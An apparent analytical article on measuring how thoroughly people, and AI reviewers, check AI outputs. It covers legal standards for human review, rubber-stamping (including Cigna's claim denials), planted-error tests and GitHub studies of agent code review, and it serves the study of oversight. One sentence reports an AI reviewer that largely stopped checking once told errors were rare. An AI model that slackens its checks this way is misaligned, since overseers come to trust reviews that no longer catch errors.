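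Even a human decision at the end of the process may not count as a human review. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender that uses it "draws strongly" on it. To show real human judgement, a lender would therefore need examples of staff departing from the score, with their reasons.

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 of the GDPR and the regulation's rules on informing people, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed. Because the authority found that the decisions were fully automated, the case doesn't settle how thorough a human review would need to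 be.

Guidance issued by the Dutch Data Protection Authority in July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use (summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). A loan officer who checks only that the model read the payslips correctly does not meet this requirement. She would also have to ask, for example, whether the applicant had just started a better-paid job.

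Article 22 of the GDPR allows some solely automated decisions, such as those that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. The person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. If 1% of applicants do so and staff review all of their cases properly, coverage is 1%, because nobody reviewed the other 99%, even though those applicants could have asked for a review.

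Since February 2026, UK law has allowed most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Whether those safeguards apply now depends largely on what counts as human involvement. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria for this. The person should assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, have the discretion and authority to alter it, be trained to understand the system, and consider the data behind the decision.

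The draft applies these criteria to every decision and rules out ad hoc spot checks as a substitute. If a lender's staff properly review 10% of refusals, the other 90% are solely automated. Review also has to come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what the person did. Designing the system doesn't count as review, because the designer never considers the individual case. But if a person sets a simple rule in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO regards the decision as that person's and the software as applying it.

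The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions may still change. The regulator's *AdTech 3.0*, dated November 13, 2026, still listed it as forthcoming.

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business "uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement" (quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025). A human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but the duties on automated decisions start in January 2027.

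A business that meets all three conditions avoids those duties, so it has an incentive to claim that its reviewers qualify. An analysis in the National Law Review suggests the work will probably fall to relatively senior staff, because junior employees seldom have the authority to change a decision. Senior staff have less time, so this condition may be hard to meet at high volumes.

California's Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires evidence from outside the AI system. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that if an employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), citing CNBC, gives managerial evaluations, peer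 reviews and personnel files as examples. Rereading the system's own explanation would not meet this standard, no matter how long a manager spent on it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about how high-risk AI systems are designed. Providers must build them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust their output too much, interpret and override that output, and stop the system. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) draws on Article 14 to help explain human involvement under the GDPR, but the two laws have different requirements. A system could satisfy Article 14 while people review very little of its output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

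EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

These rules differ in how much they specify about proof. Reasonable evidence for each would be:

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The reviewer's authority and competence, the data they considered, and cases in which they departed from the system's output |
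| UK draft guidance | A record for every decision of what the person did before it took effect, and proof of their training |
| California privacy regulations | Training in how to interpret the output, the other information analysed, and written authority to change the decision |
| California Senate Bill 947 | The separate information that corroborated the decision |
| AI Act Article 14 | Design documents, and trials in which people successfully interpreted, overrode and stopped the system |

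Of these tests, only the biometric rule requires a second person. An invoker with enough knowledge and authority could satisfy the others, so a company that wants independent review has to add that requirement itself.

### AI reviewers

AI systems now also review code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) describes a tool that sends several agents to look for bugs in each pull request. The agents check their findings to remove false alarms, rank the bugs by severity and post comments. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. Anthropic runs the tool on nearly all of its own pull requests. The share that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before it did so to 54% afterwards.

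This is a large gain in checking. In one case the tool flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, which suggests that false alarms are rare but doesn't measure how many bugs the tool missed.

The 54% figure includes comments by AI reviewers, so the rise from 16% does not show that human coverage increased. Anthropic does not report how many pull requests received a substantive comment from a person after the change. That share could have stayed at 16%, fallen because people relied on the tool, or risen because the tool drew their attention to problems. People remained responsible for approval throughout. If a person had to approve every pull request both before and after the change, coverage measured by approval was 100% both times,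 however closely people read. Anthropic says customers have told it that many pull requests get a skim rather than a close read.

The tool examined nearly all the pull requests but often found nothing worth raising, so the 54% figure understates its coverage. It reported problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and 31% of those under 50 lines. The share of pull requests with comments therefore depends partly on how large and how faulty the changes are.

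In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Many teams use both AI and human reviewers, since 82% said people review most or all AI-generated code. Most respondents (74%) also said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, but that may mean reading only a few lines. A person who looks only at flags has done exception-based review, and if the tool flags nothing, the change may go unread.

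### Whether AI review should count

Some companies already let AI review replace human review for part of their work. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. CodeRabbit tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and sends changes to a human reviewer if the engineer who made them has previously shipped risky changes without asking for review. The argument for relying on AI review is that people are short of time and often skim, whereas software can examine every change. A person who approves a change after ten seconds may well catch less than an AI reviewer that works on it for 20 minutes.

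Claude finds real bugs in code written by Claude, but the writer and the reviewer may share blind spots. This is a better objection than the sweeping one from a user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code*, who said that such review "does not even meet minimum safety standard". Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 errors and a person catches 60. If their misses are unrelated, about eight errors will get past both. If the person also misses all 20 that the AI reviewer missed, then 20 will get through and the person's review adds nothing. The same arithmetic applies to an AI writer and an AI reviewer built on one model, and a team can find out how much their misses overlap only by testing them on known errors.

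Human review has benefits besides catching bugs. Osmani argues that it spreads knowledge of the system through a team, and asks how the engineer on call will repair code at 2 a.m. if even the person who submitted it can't explain it. An AI reviewer that caught every bug would not solve that problem. It wouldn't satisfy the legal tests either, because a decision that one automated system makes and another approves still involves no person.

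These arguments support using AI review widely but reporting it separately. Whether it can replace a human check depends on its measured detection rate for that kind of work, and independent evidence is still thin. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe the empirical evidence as limited in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, a study of developers' feedback on CodeRabbit. Even where replacement is justified, no person has seen the output, so it should not be counted in the numerator of human coverage. The report should still include AI review, because readers would otherwise assume that nothing had checked the work that no person reviewed.

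For the 1,000 pull requests, a full account would need four counts. "Reviewed by a person" here means that the review met the strictest test:

| | Reviewed by AI | Not reviewed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 390 | 10 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 560 | 40 |

Human coverage is 40% and AI coverage is 95%. The company could truthfully say that 96% of its pull requests were reviewed, but a customer who took this to mean human review would be wrong about 560 of them.

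## Measuring how thorough the reviews are

A reviewer can have the right knowledge, full authority to say no and no stake in the work, and still approve an output without reading it. This is rubber-stamping, and nominal coverage counts it as a review like any other. Effective coverage instead weights each review by its detection rate, or chance of catching an error:

Effective coverage = Σdᵢ / N

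The sum runs over the reviewed outputs, dᵢ is the detection rate for the review of output i, and N is the total number of outputs, reviewed or not.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 letters to customers in a week and staff approve 600 of them. They approve 240 too fast to have read them, and read the other 360:

| | Outputs | Detection rate | Outputs × detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved too fast to read | 240 | 0.05 | 12 |
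| Read | 360 | 0.6 | 216 |
| Not reviewed | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 228 |

Nominal coverage is 60% and effective coverage is 22.8%. If 100 of the letters contain an error and the errors are spread evenly, reviewers will catch about 23 of them on average, though someone who saw only the nominal figure might expect 60.

If staff rushed through another 240 letters, nominal coverage would rise to 84% but effective coverage only to 24%. If they instead carefully read the 240 they now rush through, nominal coverage would stay at 60% and effective coverage would rise to 36%.

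Effective coverage equals the expected share of errors caught only if errors are equally common in all three groups. Suppose reviewers skim the letters that look routine, and only 1% of those contain an error, compared with 10% of the letters they read and 5% of those nobody reviewed. The 1,000 letters then contain about 58 errors, and reviewers catch about 22 of them, or 37%. Skimming can therefore be sensible if reviewers are good at telling which letters are safe, but someone has to check a sample of the skimmed letters to find out whether they are.

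Detection rates also vary with the kind of error and the difficulty of the work. A reviewer may catch nearly every misspelled name but few missing warnings. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Labelling it as written by a person or by an AI system made no clear difference. A team that measures detection on simple outputs and applies the result to complex ones will probably overstate its effective coverage.

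### Comparing approvals with hours

Anyone can test a coverage claim by dividing the total time reviewers have by the number of outputs they approve. If 12 reviewers with six hours each approve 5,400 letters a day, their 72 hours allow an average of 48 seconds per letter.

If the letters are 600 words long and nobody on the team can read carefully at more than 300 words a minute, a proper review takes at least two minutes. The team has time for at most 2,160 such reviews a day, so at least 60% of its approvals were given without a proper review.

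This check can show that a claim is impossible but not that it is true. With 1,500 approvals a day, the team would have almost three minutes for each letter, but reviewers might not use that time to read. The calculation also has to count only hours spent reviewing. If meetings take up two of the six hours, the average falls from 48 seconds to 32.

### Cigna's doctors

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes how Cigna, a large US health insurer, used an algorithm called PxDx to review claims. The algorithm, which was more than a decade old, compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. Company doctors then signed off on denials for the mismatches in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents,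 Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had worked on nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

A doctor signed each of these denials, so nominal coverage was 100%. Effective coverage is unknown, because it depends on how many wrong denials the doctors would have caught. The speed of the reviews doesn't prove the denials were wrong. The former Cigna executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that it cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. But former employees said the doctors did not see patients' records, so they could not have caught an error that only the records would reveal.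 In one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test and upheld its decision on appeal. An outside doctor then read the patient's record and found that the test had been medically necessary.

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the algorithm. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' account was true, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients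 had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty go ahead.

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It says doctors approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim. No trial has tested either account. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

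### Time per review and material opened

Most review software records when a person opened an output and when they decided on it, so time per review is the easiest way to measure individual reviews. The team sets a minimum time that rises with the length of the output, such as two minutes for a 600-word letter, and counts faster approvals as unread. For code or spreadsheets, where reading speed is less informative, the team can time several good reviewers on outputs with a known error and set the minimum at the shortest time in which any of them found it.

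A review time below the floor is strong evidence that nobody read the output, unless an expert rejected it at a glance. Exceeding the floor is only weak evidence of reading, because the timer keeps running while the reviewer answers the phone, and reviewers who learn where the floor is can open a letter, wait two minutes and approve it. Logging scrolling and typing helps identify accidental idle time, but a reviewer can still fake a review with little extra effort.

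The next easiest measure to collect is the share of the output that the reviewer opened. Someone who opens six of the ten files in a pull request can't have seen an error in the other four, so the share opened limits the detection rate. If errors are equally likely in all ten files and the reviewer catches 60% of those in the files she opens, her detection rate for the whole pull request is 36%. But she may not read every file she opens, and some files, such as automatically generated ones, may not need reading.

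The same measure can cover the documents behind an output. The Cigna dispute is partly about these documents. The company says doctors review codes and policies, but its critics think they should have opened the patient's file.

### Rejections and edits

Reviewers who read carefully will reject some outputs unless the system is nearly perfect. If e is the share of outputs that contain an error, d the detection rate and f the share of good outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, the rejection rate is e × d + (1 − e) × f.

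A low rejection rate may mean that the outputs are good or that reviewers are missing errors. Perfect reviewers reject 1% of outputs if 1% are wrong, and reviewers who miss nine errors in ten also reject 1% if 10% are wrong. The team needs a separate estimate of the error rate to tell these cases apart.

The consultancy BCG suggests comparing the rejection rate in use with the rate during testing. In its example, a company expects 20% of answers to be wrong but reviewers flag only 5%, so they catch at most a quarter of the errors. The conclusion holds only if the system errs as often in use as it did in testing, and BCG notes that a large gap may instead mean that the system's performance has changed. Testers often choose hard cases, which would produce such a gap even with excellent reviewers.

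Edits are easy to count when people can change a draft before it goes out, as with AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Researchers often measure edits by edit distance, roughly the number of characters or words that differ between the draft and the final message. But people may edit a draft to suit their style without checking it carefully. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and a doctor could shorten one without checking the dose it mentioned.

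Unused drafts are equally hard to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply. Counting each unused draft as a rejection would therefore greatly overstate how many drafts were carefully reviewed.

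### Second reviewers

A second person can review a sample of the same outputs without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. This takes more reviewer time, but it reveals errors that the first reviewer missed.

The simplest summary is how often two reviewers agree, but it is misleading when errors are rare. Two reviewers who approve everything agree 100% of the time. If each instead rejects 2% of outputs at random, they still agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be about zero for the reviewers who reject at random.

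Counting the errors each person found is more useful. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 real errors in the sample and the second finds 24, with 18 found by both. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second's 24, which suggests a detection rate of 75%. The second caught 18 of the first's 30, or 60%. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40 errors. Together they found 36, so about four got past both.

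This calculation assumes that the two people miss errors independently, which is often untrue. If a kind of error is hard for everybody, both will miss it, and the method will underestimate the number of errors and overestimate the detection rates. People can also disagree because the rules are unclear. Two careful people may disagree about whether a letter's tone is too cold, so someone has to decide which reported errors are real.

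### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure the detection rate is to insert outputs with known errors among the real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. This method also takes the most work, because somebody has to write realistic errors and the software has to keep the planted outputs from reaching customers when reviewers approve them. Coverage should exclude planted outputs from both its numerator and its denominator.

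In a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine, Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area in this way. They gave the doctors 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors could edit each reply before "sending" it. The errors were factual mistakes or omissions that could have harmed a patient, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors did not adequately address them, which implies a detection rate of 25% to 35%. All but one doctor sent at least one reply that contained an error, Medical Economics reports.

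The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited and fixed at most 35%, so at least 20% were edited but still wrong when sent. An edit log would make those reviews look careful. The doctors' own opinions were no better a guide, since epocrates reports that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

This was a small simulation with no real patients, and doctors may be more careful when someone could get hurt. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. If a real tool makes far fewer mistakes, doctors will have less reason to stay alert and may catch an even smaller share of them.

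Planting errors can also make reviewers read more closely than usual, which changes what is being measured. If 1% of real outputs are wrong and the team makes another 4% wrong on purpose, errors will be about five times as common as usual. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the same person writes them all. Copying errors from past incidents helps, as long as the reviewers don't remember them.

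The estimate needs a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the detection rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. If one reviewer catches 6 of 10, the range is 31% to 83%, which is too wide to judge her by.

A team can use time records to sort reviews into those above and below the reading floor, then use planted errors to estimate a detection rate for each group. In the example of the 1,000 letters, if the rate of 0.6 came from 50 planted errors, effective coverage would be between 18% and 28%. That range is wide, but even its upper end is less than half of the nominal 60%.

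### Whether reviewers become less careful

A team that measures detection once may find that the figure goes out of date. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined whether people review AI-written code less closely as they see more of it. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents, using 11,429 reviews from public GitHub projects in the first seven months of 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the first tenth with the last:

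| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% less. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time in the queue, so it does not show that reviewers read more closely.

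Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this best, meaning that reviewers have good experiences with the agents and start to inspect less closely. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect as closely as before, yet the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But I would expect the same pattern if the code had improved, because reviewers have less to say about code with fewer faults.

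 The agents also received updates during those months, and the study has no measure of code quality.

Some of its other evidence favours habituation, though not decisively. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so the work had probably not become much easier. In the same projects, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests in January 2025 and 37.8% of people's. By June they approved the agents' work about 10 percentage points more often. That rules out a general loss of strictness, but better agents would produce the same result.

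Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) followed up on the same data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looking for signs of declining care in the comments. They found none in four common measures, including how varied the vocabulary was, how often comments referred to specific code and how often they requested action. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were as informative as before.

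A more complex analysis did detect changes in individual reviewers' comments, but the direction of change varied from person to person. A model trained on this analysis to tell early comments from late ones reached an F1 score of 0.74, barely above the 0.71 it would have got by always guessing "late". Approval rates also tended to change before the specificity of comments did, so a manager who waits for comments to become vague will probably get no early warning.

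Other evidence seems to contradict the idea that oversight is weakening. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61.1% of 239 practitioners said they require more evidence before approving AI-written changes than human-written ones, though they may not apply the standards they report when they are busy. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. They present this as the opposite of the habituation that Yu and colleagues describe.

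The two findings are compatible because one concerns how many pull requests people review and the other how closely they review them. They also cover mostly different months. If coverage rose from 50% to 86%, the average detection rate would have to fall by more than 40% for effective coverage to decline. Neither study measured detection, so they don't show whether effective coverage of agents' code rose or fell.

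### Why rare errors get less attention

When errors are rare, careful reading brings little visible reward. Suppose a review takes two minutes and the reviewer catches every error. At an error rate of 10%, she finds one about every 20 minutes. At 0.1%, she finds one about every 33 hours of reviewing, which is roughly a full work week.

Reviewers can also skim for a long time without noticing any consequences. If 1% of outputs contain an error, someone who approves 50 without reading them has a 60% chance of approving no errors. If they do approve one, they may never hear about it. BCG describes how reviewers who see no errors at first come to trust the system, until their checks become cursory or stop. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* mostly stopped checking when the researchers told it that errors were rare, so this can happen without boredom or fatigue.

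People also get tired, and Yu and colleagues cite Mackworth's work on the vigilance decrement, a decline in how well people detect things during a long watch. They also mention the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to alarms after many false ones. This effect matters for exception-based review, where most flags may be harmless.

Employers can make all of this worse by rewarding speed. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly dashboard that let more than 70 doctors compare their case counts, according to reporting reposted by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation. Three former medical directors said the dashboard showed that the company valued speed. Cigna replied that it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp denials and expects thorough, objective reviews. A company that counts reviews every month but never measures how often reviewers catch errors will struggle to enforce that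 rule.

### Restoring attention

Several remedies are plausible, but there is little evidence that they work. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals by one person, and showing reviewers their approval rate alongside later defects, but they tested none of these. Rotation may also send code to people who know it less well. A long run of approvals is, on its own, weak evidence of careless reviewing. If 2% of outputs were wrong, a perfect reviewer would still have a 36% chance of approving 50 in a row.

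BCG recommends that AI systems show reviewers the evidence against their answers as well as the evidence for them. For example, a system that checks whether permit applications are complete would point out a supporting document that may be missing pages. But if the system overlooks the missing pages, its list of counterevidence will omit them, and a reviewer who relies on the list may not check the document herself. BCG also suggests adding a simple button for reporting errors and telling reviewers immediately when they miss a planted error. It says these reminders are often enough to keep people careful, but gives no figures.

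Limiting each reviewer's workload gives each review more time, but it raises effective coverage only if detection improves enough to offset the drop in the number of items reviewed. If the 12 reviewers who approve 5,400 letters a day at 48 seconds each see every letter the system writes, nominal coverage is 100%. A limit of 180 reviews per person a day would give them two minutes for each letter but reduce nominal coverage to 40%. With a detection rate of 0.6 at that pace, effective coverage would be 24%. The limit would raise effective coverage if the detection rate at 48 seconds is below 0.24, and lower it if the rate is above that.

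A team can test whether the workload limit helps reviewers catch more errors by randomly assigning them to the limit or to their usual workload for a few weeks, planting the same kinds of errors in both groups' work, and comparing the share each group catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, the team would need roughly 100 planted errors in each group, and somewhat more if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. The same design would work for testing a new screen layout or a rotation schedule.

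## Worked example: AI-written code changes on GitHub

GitHub is the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Anyone can read a public project's pull requests and the comments on them, so researchers can calculate review coverage for thousands of projects. In studies published in 2026, the share of AI agents' pull requests that had a review ranged from 16% to 89%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

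### No review and no human review

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in projects with at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks from GitHub users. The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset that other researchers collected in 2025. Most had no review on record, and AI agents alone had reviewed most of the others:

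| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |
| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |

A person took part in 5,350 pull requests (1,316 plus 4,034), so human coverage was 15.9%. The other 84.1% had no human review on record, and 61.4% of all pull requests had no review at all. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) mistakenly cites 61.4% as the share without human review records.

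People also leave plenty of human-written code without comment, so the 15.9% should be compared with the rate for pull requests by people. In projects where the sample includes pull requests by both agents and people, the two rates were similar. A person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the 9,616 pull requests by agents and 30.8% of the 5,574 by people. In the other projects, the rate for agents works out at 10.2% (2,454 of 23,980). The data don't show why it is so much lower, but in some of these projects, one person may work with an agent and have nobody else to ask for a review.

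AI reviewers were also more prominent on agents' work. In projects with both human-written and agent-written pull requests, people reviewed 16.5% of the human-written ones without any AI reviewer, but only 5.7% of the agent-written ones.

### Why "lgtm" counts as human review

Duma and colleagues used text-matching rules to sort people's comments. A comment that pairs an agent's name with a command, such as telling GitHub's Copilot to fix a test, counts as steering the agent. A command to other software, such as "/rebase", counts as automation. All other comments count as human review, including "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

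They first tried to separate brief remarks like these from substantive feedback, but merged the two because the people labelling the comments often disagreed about which was which. This was sensible, because "lgtm" can follow an hour of reading or none. When they checked 800 comments by hand, the rules had sorted 96.5% correctly. That shows the rules can separate the three categories, but not how many of the "human review" comments involved any reading.

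Steering is a bigger problem for the coverage figure. In the projects with both kinds of pull request, it made up 25.9% of people's comments on agents' work and 1.6% of their comments on human-written work. The 15.9% includes every pull request on which a person commented, even if they only told the agent to run the tests again. But some steering does show careful reading. Someone who tells an agent to fix the rounding in a refund total has found an error. The published counts don't show how many pull requests had only steering comments, so nobody can recalculate coverage with those pull requests excluded.

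### Merged changes and the trend since mid-2025

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University followed 2,860 public projects until February 2026, counting only merged pull requests. Both agents and people had opened pull requests in each project. The share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people's pull requests.

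A minority of projects accounted for the fall in the share of agents' work merged without review. In every month, the median project merged almost none of its agents' work unreviewed. The proportion of projects with agent-written changes that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Meanwhile, the median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours. That fits with more people looking at the pull requests, though some of the extra time may have been spent waiting.

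Projects that skipped some reviews seem to have been selective about which ones. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without human review, compared with 41% of refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose by perceived risk. But tests may be a poor choice for skipping review, because a faulty test can let later errors through.

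In the same study, the average project merged 34.5% of its agents' pull requests with no human review over the whole period, compared with 30.5% of people's. The 34.5% figure is much higher than 12% partly because it includes the early months, and partly because it gives every project the same weight. If one project merges 1,000 pull requests, 5% of them unreviewed, and another merges ten, 60% of them unreviewed, the pooled rate across all 1,010 is 5.5%, but the average of the two projects' rates is 32.5%. The pooled rate is the better guide to how much unreviewed code people are merging, while the average is better for estimating what a project picked at random does.

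### How the invoker reverses the comparison

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. These are averages across projects, as shares of all merged pull requests:

| People who took part | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the invoker or author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

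For human-written code, independent review coverage is the sum of the last two rows, or 48.0%. For agent-written code, the same data give two different rates, depending on who counts as the author. If the invoker is the author and the agent is her tool, a review by her alone is not independent, and coverage is 4.6% + 20.8% = 25.4%, about half the human rate. If the agent is the author, her review is independent, and coverage is 40.1% + 25.4% = 65.5%, well above the human rate.

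GitHub takes the stricter view for its own coding agent and does not count approval by the person who requested the agent's work towards a project's required reviews (Manji, 2026, *Who Approved This?*). The stricter view is also the safer choice for a published figure, but describing the 40.1% as unreviewed would be misleading, since a person did take part.

Agarwal and colleagues classified reviews by who took part, so their categories don't show how closely these invokers looked. A one-word comment from the invoker would be enough to count as taking part. By the same rule, a programmer who replied to a bot on her own pull request would be counted in the 21.5%.

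Some studies unintentionally let account names determine whether the person who invoked an agent counts as the author or an independent reviewer. Agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the user's own account, whereas Copilot and Cognition's Devin use bot accounts. Comparing account names therefore makes a Codex user the author and a Devin user an independent reviewer. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' merged pull requests intended to speed up software and found that users merged their own agent's work in 81% of cases for Codex and 95% for Cursor. For Copilot and Devin, a different account merged the work in every case where GitHub recorded who merged it, but that account could belong to the person who requested the work.

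One of their examples comes from Cal.com, a scheduling service. Devin's pull request names the person who requested it, and an account that appears to belong to that person suggested a stricter test and merged the change. A second maintainer (someone who looks after the project) approved it, so the change had independent review. Even without that approval, the requester's suggestion would have counted as a third-party comment.

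In a broader comparison from *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the account that submitted the pull request also merged it for 77.5% of merged agent-written changes and 57.6% of merged human-written ones, so merging your own work is common even without AI.

### Comments, approvals and revisions

Qi and colleagues mainly studied code changes intended to make software faster. To compare agents with people, they also collected all the pull requests that both groups opened in five busy projects between January and June 2025. Agents opened 1,059, nearly all by Devin, and people opened 953. Another account had reviewed or commented on 89% of the agents' pull requests and 95% of people's. But another account had approved only 35% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 53% of people's.

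The 89% includes comments that AI wrote. In crewAI, a project for building AI agents, 162 of the agents' pull requests had no third-party comment except an AI-written review posted from a maintainer's account. Removing those lowers the figure for all five projects from 89% to about 74%. The human figure may include some such comments too.

A comment on a pull request can be weak evidence of human review, as two pull requests in crewAI show. Devin proposed deleting two lines of code, and two minutes later the maintainer's account posted an AI-written review. Devin closed the pull request, unapproved, after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and another contributor approved the change within seven minutes. Both pull requests count towards the 89% and 95%, but only the second was approved by someone other than its author.

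The low approval rate for agents' pull requests doesn't prove that people ignored them, because reviewers may have read them and decided against them. The five projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of people's. Among merged pull requests, however, another account had approved about 81% of the agents' and 64% of people's, as calculated from rounded percentages. Many human authors merged their own work without approval, which bot accounts seldom could.

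This difference is extreme at Airbyte, a company that makes tools for moving data. Other accounts approved only 17 of 162 human-written pull requests, but the project merged 152, so at most 11% of the merged changes had third-party approval. Other accounts approved 63 of 71 agent-written pull requests, or 89%. The pattern was reversed at crewAI, where other accounts approved 205 of 284 human-written pull requests and 31 of 283 agent-written ones. The five-project totals of 35% against 53% describe neither project well.

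Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked for evidence that review had changed the code. They read 364 merged pull requests by agents and found no observable feedback loop in 288 (79.1%), meaning that the agent had not revised its work after feedback and no reviewer had added their own changes. Reviewers had visibly shaped 56 pull requests, and the record for the other 20 was unclear.

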